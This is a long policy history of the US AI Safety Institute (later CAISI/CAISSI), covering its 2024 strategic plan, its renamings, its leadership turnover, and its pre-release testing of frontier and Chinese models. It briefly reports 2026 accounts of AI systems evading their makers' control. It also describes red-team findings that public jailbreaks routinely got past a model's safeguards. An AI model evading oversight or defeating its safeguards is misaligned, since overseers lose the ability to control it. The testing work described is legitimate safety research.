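# The US AI Safety Institute's Strategic Vision of May 2024

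## What the document says and how it was received

On 21 May 2024 the US Department of Commerce published *The United States Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute: Vision, Mission, and Strategic Goals* (the Strategic Vision), a nine-page plan for the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). AISI was a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. The department had announced it six months earlier to test the most capable AI models and write guidance on making them safe. The office, still part of NIST, has since changed its name and received a different mandate, so the Strategic Vision is a useful baseline for judging how the original idea changed.

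### Where the institute came from

AISI grew out of an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The first of the eight principles in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is that AI must be safe and secure, and the first requirement listed under it is "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems". The order also defines "dual-use foundation models" as large models, trained on broad data, that perform well (or could easily be modified to perform well) at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

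According to TechFreedom (2024), a technology policy think tank, the order directed the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to develop guidelines and best practices for AI safety and security. Two days after the order was signed, the department announced a new institute, AISI, to help with this work. The announcement, *At the Direction of President Biden* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023), gave AISI the job of facilitating standards for the safety, security and testing of models, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments for researchers.

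AISI received no regulatory power, so it could not demand access to a model, block a release or fine anyone. The order did require companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly ten times what the leading models of the day had used, to report them to the government along with their safety tests. But a different part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was responsible for that requirement. Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, explained the division in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, on 31 July 2024. She added that AISI would not confine itself to models above the threshold, because smaller and more efficient models were also gaining surprising capabilities. She was interested in frontier models, meaning the most capable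 general-purpose models of their time, whatever their size.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo timed the release of the Strategic Vision for the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. In the accompanying Department of Commerce press release, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, she also announced plans for an international network of AI safety institutes and a meeting in the San Francisco area later that year.

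### The argument for safety

The Strategic Vision rests on two principles: people will get the full benefits of AI only if it is safe, and making it safe takes scientific research. Together they justify putting AISI in a measurement laboratory, because if nobody yet knows how to establish that a model is safe, someone has to work that out before rules or guidance can be of much use.

The strategic vision also argues that safety work speeds up innovation rather than slowing the industry down. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) quotes the line "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." Kelly made the same argument at CSIS when her interviewer, Gregory Allen, raised the open letter calling for a pause in AI research. Allen drew an analogy with electric cars, which far fewer people would buy if they had a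 10 percent chance of bursting into flames.

Each step in this argument depends on an assumption. Safety leads to trust only if customers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, so someone credible has to publish results they can understand. Trust leads to adoption only where distrust was the obstacle, and price or usefulness may matter more. ChatGPT, for example, found a mass audience most of a year before AISI existed. The step from adoption to innovation is probably the most plausible, since wide use brings developers revenue and information about what fails.

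The analogy with cars is also imperfect because a burning car hurts its owner, whereas the gravest risks within AISI's remit fall on other people. A bank that licenses a language model loses nothing directly when a stranger uses the same model to plan a biological attack, so it has little reason to pay extra for protection. Kelly replied at CSIS that industry has "a real incentive to get this right", because an accident could seriously hold back innovation. That seems true of the industry as a whole, but the incentive is weaker for any single company, which would bear only part of the damage its carelessness caused. She also replied, more convincingly, that preventing threats to national security and public safety is a core function of government, which justifies the institute's existence without any appeal to trust or adoption.

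An honest tester will sometimes find that a model is dangerous, and saying so ought to reduce trust and slow adoption. A reputation for candour may well make good results more believable in the long run, but an office that has promoted testing as a way to encourage innovation could find it awkward to announce its first bad result.

### Five gaps in the science

AISI identifies five obstacles to a mature science of AI safety. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, the private body that coordinates US standards work, reproduces the list. In paraphrase:

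- Experts do not share accepted definitions of AI safety.
- Methods of testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV, NIST's term for checking what a system does and whether it meets its purpose) are too immature to give a full picture of risk.
- Nobody has scientifically established which measures reduce risk at each stage, from design to deployment.
- Researchers do not understand well enough how a model's architecture and design shape its behaviour.
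- Industry, civil society and governments coordinate on safety only loosely and case by case.

The fourth gap makes the second much harder to close. An engineer who understands why a bridge holds can infer from a few load tests how it will bear other loads. Researchers lack a comparable understanding of AI models, so they cannot reliably infer from a model's test results how it will behave in other situations. Kelly conceded at CSIS that even some developers could not explain their models' outputs and kept being surprised by new capabilities. This lack of understanding is the main reason the document puts research first.

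### Three goals and seven kinds of project

| Goal | Kinds of project |
|---|---|
| 1. Advance the science of AI safety | Technical research on safety guidelines, tools and techniques; TEVV of advanced models before deployment; TEVV to understand and document existing risks |
| 2. Articulate, demonstrate and disseminate the practices of AI safety | Publishing metrics, benchmarks and other means of assessing risk; publishing guidelines on reducing risk |
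| 3. Support institutions, communities and coordination around AI safety | Promoting the adoption of AISI's guidance and tests; building an international network on safety science |

The research under goal 1 was to cover topics such as detecting synthetic content (text, images, audio or video made by AI), keeping models secure, and building safeguards into them. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it, looking for potential and emerging risks. The other kind of testing documents existing risks. Both kinds cover AI agents, which carry out sequences of actions on their own. Under goal 2, AISI would turn what it learned into material for others to use, one part on measuring risk and the other on reducing it.

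Goal 3 attracted attention mostly for the international network, because Raimondo announced it on the same day. The other half of the goal is getting people to use AISI's work. In the United States, its main means of doing this was the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and civil society groups that advised the institute. Kelly told CSIS that it had just set up task forces on subjects including biosecurity and safeguards. Abroad, she wanted the institutes to avoid duplicating one another's work and to agree on how to measure things. Allen said companies would benefit if the European Union and the United States calculated a safety score in the same way, even if the EU insisted on a ten and the US accepted a five.

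Nextgov also noted AISI's three guiding principles, "possible", "actionable" and "sustainable", which match the three goals in order. Science makes safety possible, published practices let people act on it, and institutions keep the effort going. The later goals also support the earlier ones, since companies that apply the guidance will find out where it fails, and partner institutes can check one another's tests. Kelly called this "a virtuous cycle of research, testing, guidance". The cycle is vulnerable at the testing stage because testing a closed model before release requires the developer's cooperation. When the document came out, AISI was relying on general promises that companies had made to the White House, and formal testing agreements followed only that summer. AISI could test an open-weight model without the developer's help, since anyone can download its trained parameters, but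 only after its release. If testing stalled, the guidance would have less evidence behind it and the partner institutes would have less to share.

AISI wanted to address risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks and the loss of human control over AI. Its description of these severe risks closely follows the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The scope is strikingly broad for such a small office. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a comparison of the British, Japanese and US bodies published that October, put AISI's staff at around a dozen and its funding at $10 million.

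### What the wording commits the institute to

On a close reading, the Strategic Vision commits AISI to very little. It says the institute "will champion" tests grounded in evidence, but it hedges the specific projects twice, saying that AISI would "aim to launch a range of projects", "some of which may seek to" do the things listed. It also says that AISI "intends" to draw on existing research and that its projects "may contribute" to reports and guidance that inform legislation. Read literally, the document would have allowed AISI to skip pre-deployment testing altogether.

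The document also has no budget, deadlines or measures of success, and it claims no legal powers. Some of these omissions are easy to excuse, since a new office that depends on annual funding and the goodwill of companies can hardly guarantee results, and the executive order had already set dates for particular pieces of guidance. Kelly boasted in July that the government had met every one of them. But any later president could cancel the order that made those dates binding, and the institute's own plan gave outsiders no standard for judging whether it was behind schedule. Araujo and colleagues found that the United States had "the most detailed set of plans" for evaluations among the three institutes, yet by October 2024 it had published no overview of the evaluations it had done. Only Britain had released substantial work of that kind.

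### A quiet welcome, and Kelly's defence

The first coverage was friendly and rather thin. MeriTalk, a news site for government technology officials, largely repeated the official announcement. Nextgov read the document as a plan for metrics and standards and stressed the lack of agreed global tests. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) welcomed AISI's recognition of the importance of standards and mentioned it in its subheading. None of the three raised objections.

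At CSIS, Allen pressed Kelly harder, asking why one office should do fundamental research, test AI and write guidance. He associated the research with the National Science Foundation and the testing with the agency that checks car safety. Kelly agreed that the combination was unusual but said the field moved too fast to separate the three. Agencies normally issue guidance and consider the job done, she said, but AISI would have to revise its advice constantly and needed people close to the research to do so. She pointed to NIST's long record in basic science and to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling AI risks that NIST had developed through years of similar work with outside experts.

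Allen also asked why industry could not do this alone, given its interest in selling safe products. Kelly answered that government had expertise that companies lacked, for example on cyber operations in the defence and intelligence agencies and on biological risks in the health and energy departments. Laboratories and nonprofits were also producing competing best practices, and she thought someone needed to set a "gold standard". Both arguments are fairly strong, though they support a government role in general more than putting every function in one office.

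McBride (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity*, attacked that last arrangement. Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, wanted NIST to keep developing measurement methods. He feared that if it also judged particular AI systems, companies and campaigners would have a reason to lobby for the results they wanted, and NIST's reputation for neutrality would suffer. He cited press reports, based on anonymous sources, that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as AISI's head of AI safety, because of his links to the effective altruism movement. The reports are weak evidence, but the worry about incentives does not depend on them. Kelly's argument for joining the functions covers the gain in speed but not how AISI would protect its test results from pressure.

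### Requests from academia and civil society

On 13 September 2024 AISI's leaders attended a closed listening session in Princeton. The Institute for Advanced Study's summary, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024), lists participants from organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation, RAND and the National Fair Housing Alliance. They asked AISI to build on the Strategic Vision by quickly clarifying how it would carry out its mission. They doubted that evaluations could be very useful while developers disclosed so little about how they trained and tested their models. They also wanted to know whether developers changed anything in response to AISI's findings, a question the Strategic Vision leaves open.

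The participants' other main request was that AISI take present harms, such as biased language models and AI failures in critical infrastructure like water supply, as seriously as security risks, which they accepted could have far-reaching consequences. One participant argued that safety depends on how a model interacts with people in a particular setting, so it is not a property of the model itself. On that view, laboratory testing misses much of what matters, and AISI needed social scientists as well as engineers.

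Kelly had already partly answered this in July, when she said that existing regulators have authority over the use of AI in lending or hiring, and that AISI concentrates on the underlying frontier models. This is a sensible way to divide scarce staff, but it is less consistent with the Strategic Vision, which covers individual rights and includes a class of projects on existing risks. The participants were therefore largely asking AISI to do work it had said it might do.

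### Objections from the right

Free-market groups directed most of their criticism at the executive order and at AISI's first draft guidance, which appeared in July 2024 and advised developers on preventing deliberate misuse of their models. In its *Comments on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the International Center for Law & Economics called the draft's approach to assessing risk overly restrictive and warned of harm to open-source development. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, objected more broadly that Biden's order appeared to let agencies turn voluntary NIST guidance into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime", as quoted in the institute's *Welcome to the Techlash*.

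NetChoice, a trade association of internet businesses, made this argument most fully in its *Comments on the Jul-2024 NIST AI Safety Paper* (2024). According to NetChoice, voluntary guidance gains force because federal agencies write NIST standards into contracts, states copy them into law, and courts consult them when deciding whether a company was negligent. Insurers and investors also ask for compliance, and foreign regulators borrow from the standards. NetChoice called the result a "quasi-regulatory framework" that Congress had never authorised, and cited recent Supreme Court decisions against agencies that claim sweeping powers without a clear mandate.

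AISI's standard reply was that its guidance was voluntary, which was legally true. But Kelly and NetChoice largely agreed on how the guidance would work and disagreed about whether that was legitimate. At CSIS, Kelly agreed with Allen that a bank's technology chief might use the document to question Google or Microsoft before buying a model, and she mentioned the federal government as another potential buyer. NetChoice's legal point looks weaker than its practical one, because the decisions it cited concern agencies that impose or cancel obligations, while any obligation here would come from the courts, states and purchasers that chose to use the guidance. Parts of its comment also deal with another agency's proposal on AI in political advertising.

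The dispute in Congress peaked on the day of Kelly's interview, when the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill to give AISI a basis in law, by voice vote. MeriTalk reported that Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, said the bill would codify a "radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House political officials and people from big technology companies. His description of the staff was partly accurate. Kelly had come from the White House, where she helped to drive the executive order, and Christiano had worked at OpenAI. Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair, replied that the institute developed voluntary guidelines and tests. The bill also had Republican sponsors, including Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, listed OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that endorsed it.

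Cruz won an amendment that, according to Transformer, would bar federal agencies from issuing guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". Six weeks later the participants in Princeton asked AISI for more work on bias, so no change to the institute's plan could have satisfied both sets of critics.

The larger threat came from outside the committee, in the Republican platform of July 2024, which promised to repeal Biden's order. Without an act of Congress, the institute had little other basis for its existence. On 7 November, two days after Donald Trump won the presidential election, the Center for AI Policy complained in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) that AISI still lacked both formal authorisation and the resources to match its responsibilities.

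## Money, leadership and two changes of name

The May 2024 plan depended on a budget that could grow with the work and a legal basis that would outlast Biden's presidency. By late 2026 there was little sign of either. The institute had changed its name twice, and in 2026 one director left within days and the next after three months.

### Ten million dollars and no statute

The institute receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November 2026. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. Araujo and colleagues gave the same figure in October 2024, so the institute's funding appears not to have changed in two years, although models had become far more capable and so harder to test thoroughly. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute,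 which is not a regulator, more money and support.

The office's small budget pushes it towards relying on companies for extra capacity. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such arrangement with Scale AI, which builds tests for AI systems. The two sides announced a joint research agreement in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale published the resulting benchmark (a standardised test) 20 months later. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could do the same in any field the government cared about. This may well be the cheapest way for the office to get good tests, but it makes the government dependent on a firm that also works for the private sector.

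Congress has been slow to give the institute a legal basis. The bill that the Senate Commerce Committee approved in July 2024 did not become law. In April 2026, MeriTalk reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was calling for a law to make the office a permanent unit of NIST, so it evidently still had no statute of its own. Without a law fixing the institute's name and duties, the Commerce Secretary could change both in a press release, with no vote in Congress.

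### From the revocation to the first renaming

Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* recounts. AISI's tasks came from that order, so its future looked uncertain. It probably survived because the Commerce Department had created it through a departmental announcement. Rescinding the order removed AISI's tasks and their deadlines but did not close it.

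Kelly left in February. CIO Dive reported that at the AI Action Summit in Paris that month, Vice President JD Vance urged other governments to take a more "deregulatory" approach, and that the United States did not join more than 60 countries in signing a statement of shared priorities. AISI had no part in the summit. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), published on 29 May, reported that AISI had narrowly escaped major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the new administration's cost-cutting office. The administration was then planning to use the name in that headline. Axios judged that the resources the administration gave NIST would reveal more about its priorities than the name would.

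Five days later, on 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety". In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

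This description is hard to believe of an institute that issued only voluntary guidance. Lutnick may have had in mind something like NetChoice's argument that such guidance becomes obligatory over time. But in the same statement he told CAISI to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards, which could become obligatory in the same way.

CAISI stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) confirmed to its advisory committee a week later. NIST itself had an acting director, and six of the seven leadership changes listed in the same presentation were acting appointments. In July the White House published its national strategy, America's AI Action Plan, which according to NIST tasked CAISI with collaborating with leading American developers. The office thus had presidential backing again, though a later president could withdraw it as easily as Trump had withdrawn Biden's.

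### The 2024 plan and the present mandate

Lutnick's statement gave CAISI six duties. In late November 2026, the office's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, carried almost the same text. It replaces "AI" with "SI", and the Information Technology Laboratory, NIST's computing division, with "NIST staff". The second renaming therefore barely changed the mandate, and nearly all the change since the Strategic Vision dates from June 2025.

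| Subject | Strategic Vision, May 2024 | Mandate since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Promote the adoption of AISI's guidance and tests | Serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research |
| Testing | Test advanced models before deployment; document existing risks | Make voluntary agreements with developers; lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security |
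| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks and loss of human control | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Guidance | Publish metrics, benchmarks and guidelines on reducing risk | Develop guidelines on measuring and improving security; help industry write voluntary standards |
| Foreign AI | No project of its own | Assess adversaries' systems, their adoption, and possible backdoors or foreign influence |
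| Other countries | Build an international network on safety science | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; ensure US "dominance" of international standards |

None of the six duties contains the word "safety", which had appeared in all three goals of the Strategic Vision. They also omit individual rights, so the civil society groups that met AISI's leaders in Princeton in 2024 lost the passage that best supported their request for work on present harms. Kelly had already left most of that work to other regulators, so this omission changed less in practice than the wording suggests.

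The omission of human control is more serious. The words "such as" allow for other dangers, but "demonstrable" favours those that a tester can already show. In June 2025 many people would have called loss of control a speculative risk. That view was much harder to hold by September 2026, when, as ABC News reported, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" after alarming reports of systems evading their makers' control. The mandate still did not mention the problem two months later. Its only reference to "covert, malicious behavior" is in a clause about adversaries' systems, so covert behaviour by an American model would have to come under the general clause on national security risks.

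The 2025 mandate also contains little about basic science, which the Strategic Vision put first. It calls for better evaluation methods and mentions "collaborative research", so CAISI could still study how models work, but it is not directed to do so.

One addition to the mandate directs the office to develop and run evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House's science office. This follows Kelly's argument that government testers can draw on expertise in other departments. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not name the health department, which Kelly had also mentioned.

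The clauses on other countries depart furthest from the original plan. In 2024 AISI wanted partner institutes to agree on measurement methods. An office charged with opposing foreign regulation can still seek that agreement, but its partners have more reason to ask whether a method it proposes is scientifically sound or chosen to benefit American companies.

### Did the core mission survive?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, welcomed the June 2025 change. Its president, Brad Carson, quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan support. Carson pointed to CAISI's focus on security vulnerabilities, model testing and the risks of both domestic and foreign systems. He said lawmakers still needed to give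 CAISI enough resources and authority.

Paulo Carvao of Harvard took nearly the opposite view a month later. Carvao (2025) accepted that the renaming might look like bureaucratic housekeeping but said it marked "a deeper change in national priorities". In his account, AISI stood for public accountability and reducing long-term risks, while CAISI put innovation, speed and global competitiveness above everything else.

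The two men focused on different parts of the same text. Carson was right that the core mission continued, if that mission is testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, with the developers' consent and from within NIST. ARI also had a tactical reason to stress continuity, because a Republican Congress was more likely to fund an office that a Republican administration had embraced. Carvao was right that the purposes of the testing had shifted from public safety towards national security and competition with other countries.

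But Carvao overstates the contrast. The Strategic Vision itself promoted safety as a way to encourage innovation, and it gave the public little means of holding AISI to account. And an administration that cared only about speed would hardly have kept a clause on testing American models for biological and chemical risks.

### Two directors gone in four months

In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns as director of CAISI and removed him within days. Burns, a researcher, had worked at the AI company Anthropic since December 2024. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised where he had worked. The administration was then in a legal battle with Anthropic, which had told the Pentagon that the military could not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

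The episode shows how hard the post is to fill. People who understand frontier models well enough to test them mostly learned to do so at the companies that build them. Critics of AISI had objected to Paul Christiano partly because of his outside ties, and a tester who came from one developer and now judges its rivals does have a conflict of interest to manage. But Burns was reportedly removed because of ties to Anthropic, while the government was fighting that company in court. A rule that depends on which companies the government favours is a poor way to protect neutrality.

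Chris Fall took over about a week later. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration, then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research. Three months later Fall resigned too, as Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* reported. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had been NIST's director since 30 June, also became CAISI's acting director.

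A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary, but nothing MeriTalk quoted from the department's praise for Fall in April suggested this. The department also expected to announce a new director within weeks, but in November ABC News reported that the post still had no permanent director. Raman can keep the office running, but he also manages a national laboratory.

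### The second renaming

The next change of name began on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order was to "replace the term" artificial intelligence. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, but the order uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

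By the next afternoon, NIST had retitled its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence* (2017), though the page still linked to the AI Risk Management Framework under the old name. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters was using the new name by 12 October, within two weeks of the order. The center gained no new duties, and the "SI systems" in its mandate are the same commercial models as before.

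### Closer to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a more important change, a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISSI about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

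In November, ABC News described a looser arrangement, in which the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. It cited two anonymous former government officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. The accounts agree on the direction of the change but leave its terms unclear, including who can now decide what CAISSI says about a model.

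Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the office's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do this work. Keegan McBride had worried in 2024 that judging particular AI systems would expose NIST to lobbying, and an informal line to the White House gives lobbyists another place to apply pressure. Ted Cruz complained the same year that White House political officials ran the institute, a description that fits the new arrangement better than it fitted AISI. No one has shown that the White House has changed a finding, but by August the office had stopped publishing its reports on some models, which makes any interference harder for outsiders to detect.

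Others think that working closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible for an office with an acting head and a flat budget, and the administration's decisions would benefit from people who understand the models. But the benefit would last only as long as the president stayed interested, and Congress would still have to approve a larger budget.

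## Testing models before release

AISI gained its first formal access to unreleased models three months after it published the Strategic Vision. On 29 August 2024, NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that AISI had signed separate memoranda of understanding with two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies would supply major new models before and after release. AISI would work with them to study how to measure and reduce risks, and would collaborate with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. UK AISI had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

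### How a voluntary test works

AISI needs a developer's consent to test a model before release. A memorandum of understanding usually can't be enforced in court, so a company that disliked AISI's questions could stop supplying models. A company that cooperates gives the testers access to a nearly finished model for a limited time before launch. The testers choose a few areas of risk, such as hacking or biology, and usually run the same tests on models already on the market to see what the new one adds. The Strategic Vision mentions automated tests of capability and red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave.

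Testers can watch what a model does but may learn little about how the developer trained it. If the training data included the test questions, for example, a high score may reflect memorization more than skill. Participants in the Princeton listening session raised the same concern about disclosure.

When they finish, the testers send their findings to the developer, who decides what to fix and when to launch, no matter how bad the results are. Publication would come after that, and NIST did not promise it when announcing the agreements.

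### The Claude 3.5 Sonnet test of autumn 2024

The first published example was a joint American and British test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The two institutes ran separate tests in four areas: biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* compares the upgraded model with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

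US AISI and UK AISI (2024) set out the procedure in a longer technical report. Staff first ran trials on a separate set of practice tasks and checked the results by hand for faults that made the model seem weaker than it was. They adjusted the prompts and the software environment, then ran the full tests. In many of these, the model worked as an agent, and the testers gave it a task, tools such as a command line, and a record of its previous steps. The model proposed an action, the software carried it out in an isolated environment, and the cycle repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

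For the hacking tasks, the institutes counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. This measure makes sense for hacking because an attacker can usually tell when an attempt has failed and try again.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| 29 hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level (UK) | 90% | 82% |
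| 14 hacking tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine learning model, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% |

Some of these differences amount to a single task. On the 14 apprentice-level tasks, 36 percent is five tasks and 29 percent is four. On the American hacking challenges, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. The results suggest that the new model was roughly as capable at hacking as models people were already using, which was useful to know before launch.

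In biology, AISI tested the model on five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks, and compared its results with those of PhD-level experts. The model did clearly worse than the experts on gene cloning, laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, and matched them on reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences, but only because the testers had given it software for analysing sequences. AISI did not test knowledge of biological weapons, and UK AISI kept its own biology findings private.

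The model's safeguards did worst in the tests. AISI tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. UK AISI also routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems. They shared their findings with Anthropic before the release.

The testers warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they expected users with more time to find better ways of using the model and of defeating its safeguards. They published the results on 19 November, four weeks after the launch, too late to help customers deciding whether to adopt the model on its first day.

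The scores are now only of historical interest, but the US and UK institutes used the same method again to test OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024, and reported the results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In October and November, the US institute had also tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B with the British and Singaporean institutes. The three institutes chose three old benchmarks, and acknowledged that some were probably too easy, because they mainly wanted practice in testing together.

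### What developers did with the results

The best evidence that developers acted on the institute's findings comes from the companies themselves. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic says that before deploying Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, it gave the US and UK institutes several versions of a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. It says their findings helped strengthen its defences.

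OpenAI gave a more specific account. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's work with NIST had uncovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities that a sophisticated attacker could have used to bypass the company's protections and take remote control of computer systems its AI agent could reach. Both companies benefit from looking responsible, so their praise for the testers deserves slightly less weight. But a company has no obvious reason to invent serious flaws in its own product, and these were well worth finding, whatever else the programme produced.

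On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. As under the original agreements, testing can take place before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may also supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. This matters because testers can learn little about whether a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to help with one.

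Five of the leading American developers were now taking part, up from two. Participation remained voluntary, but CAISI gained indirect influence because a poor evaluation could now lose a company a government sale. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement.

### Chinese models

Since 2025 nearly all of CAISI's published evaluations have covered open-weight models from China, which it can test without the developers' consent. On 30 September 2025 it reported that several DeepSeek models trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and it warned about censorship. It then evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released that November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

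The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, is more informative because it explains how the office calculates a gap. CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model succeeds with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where the function σ converts any number into a probability. Fitting this formula to thousands of results gives CAISI one score per model.

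DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale, where each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 therefore had about 14 times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving the same task. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only two months.

CAISI had some reason to find a large gap, given its mandate to secure American dominance in standards. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, included tests that the developers could not have trained on, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that did not suit the administration. The larger weakness is that a single score does not show how uneven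 the gap is. DeepSeek V4 was close to the best American models in mathematics and science, but far behind them in hacking.

The next assessment covered GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI finished it on 8 July 2026 and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 and several American models, which it tested with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities.

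| Test (percent) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known software flaws | 21.4 | no result | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking challenges | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
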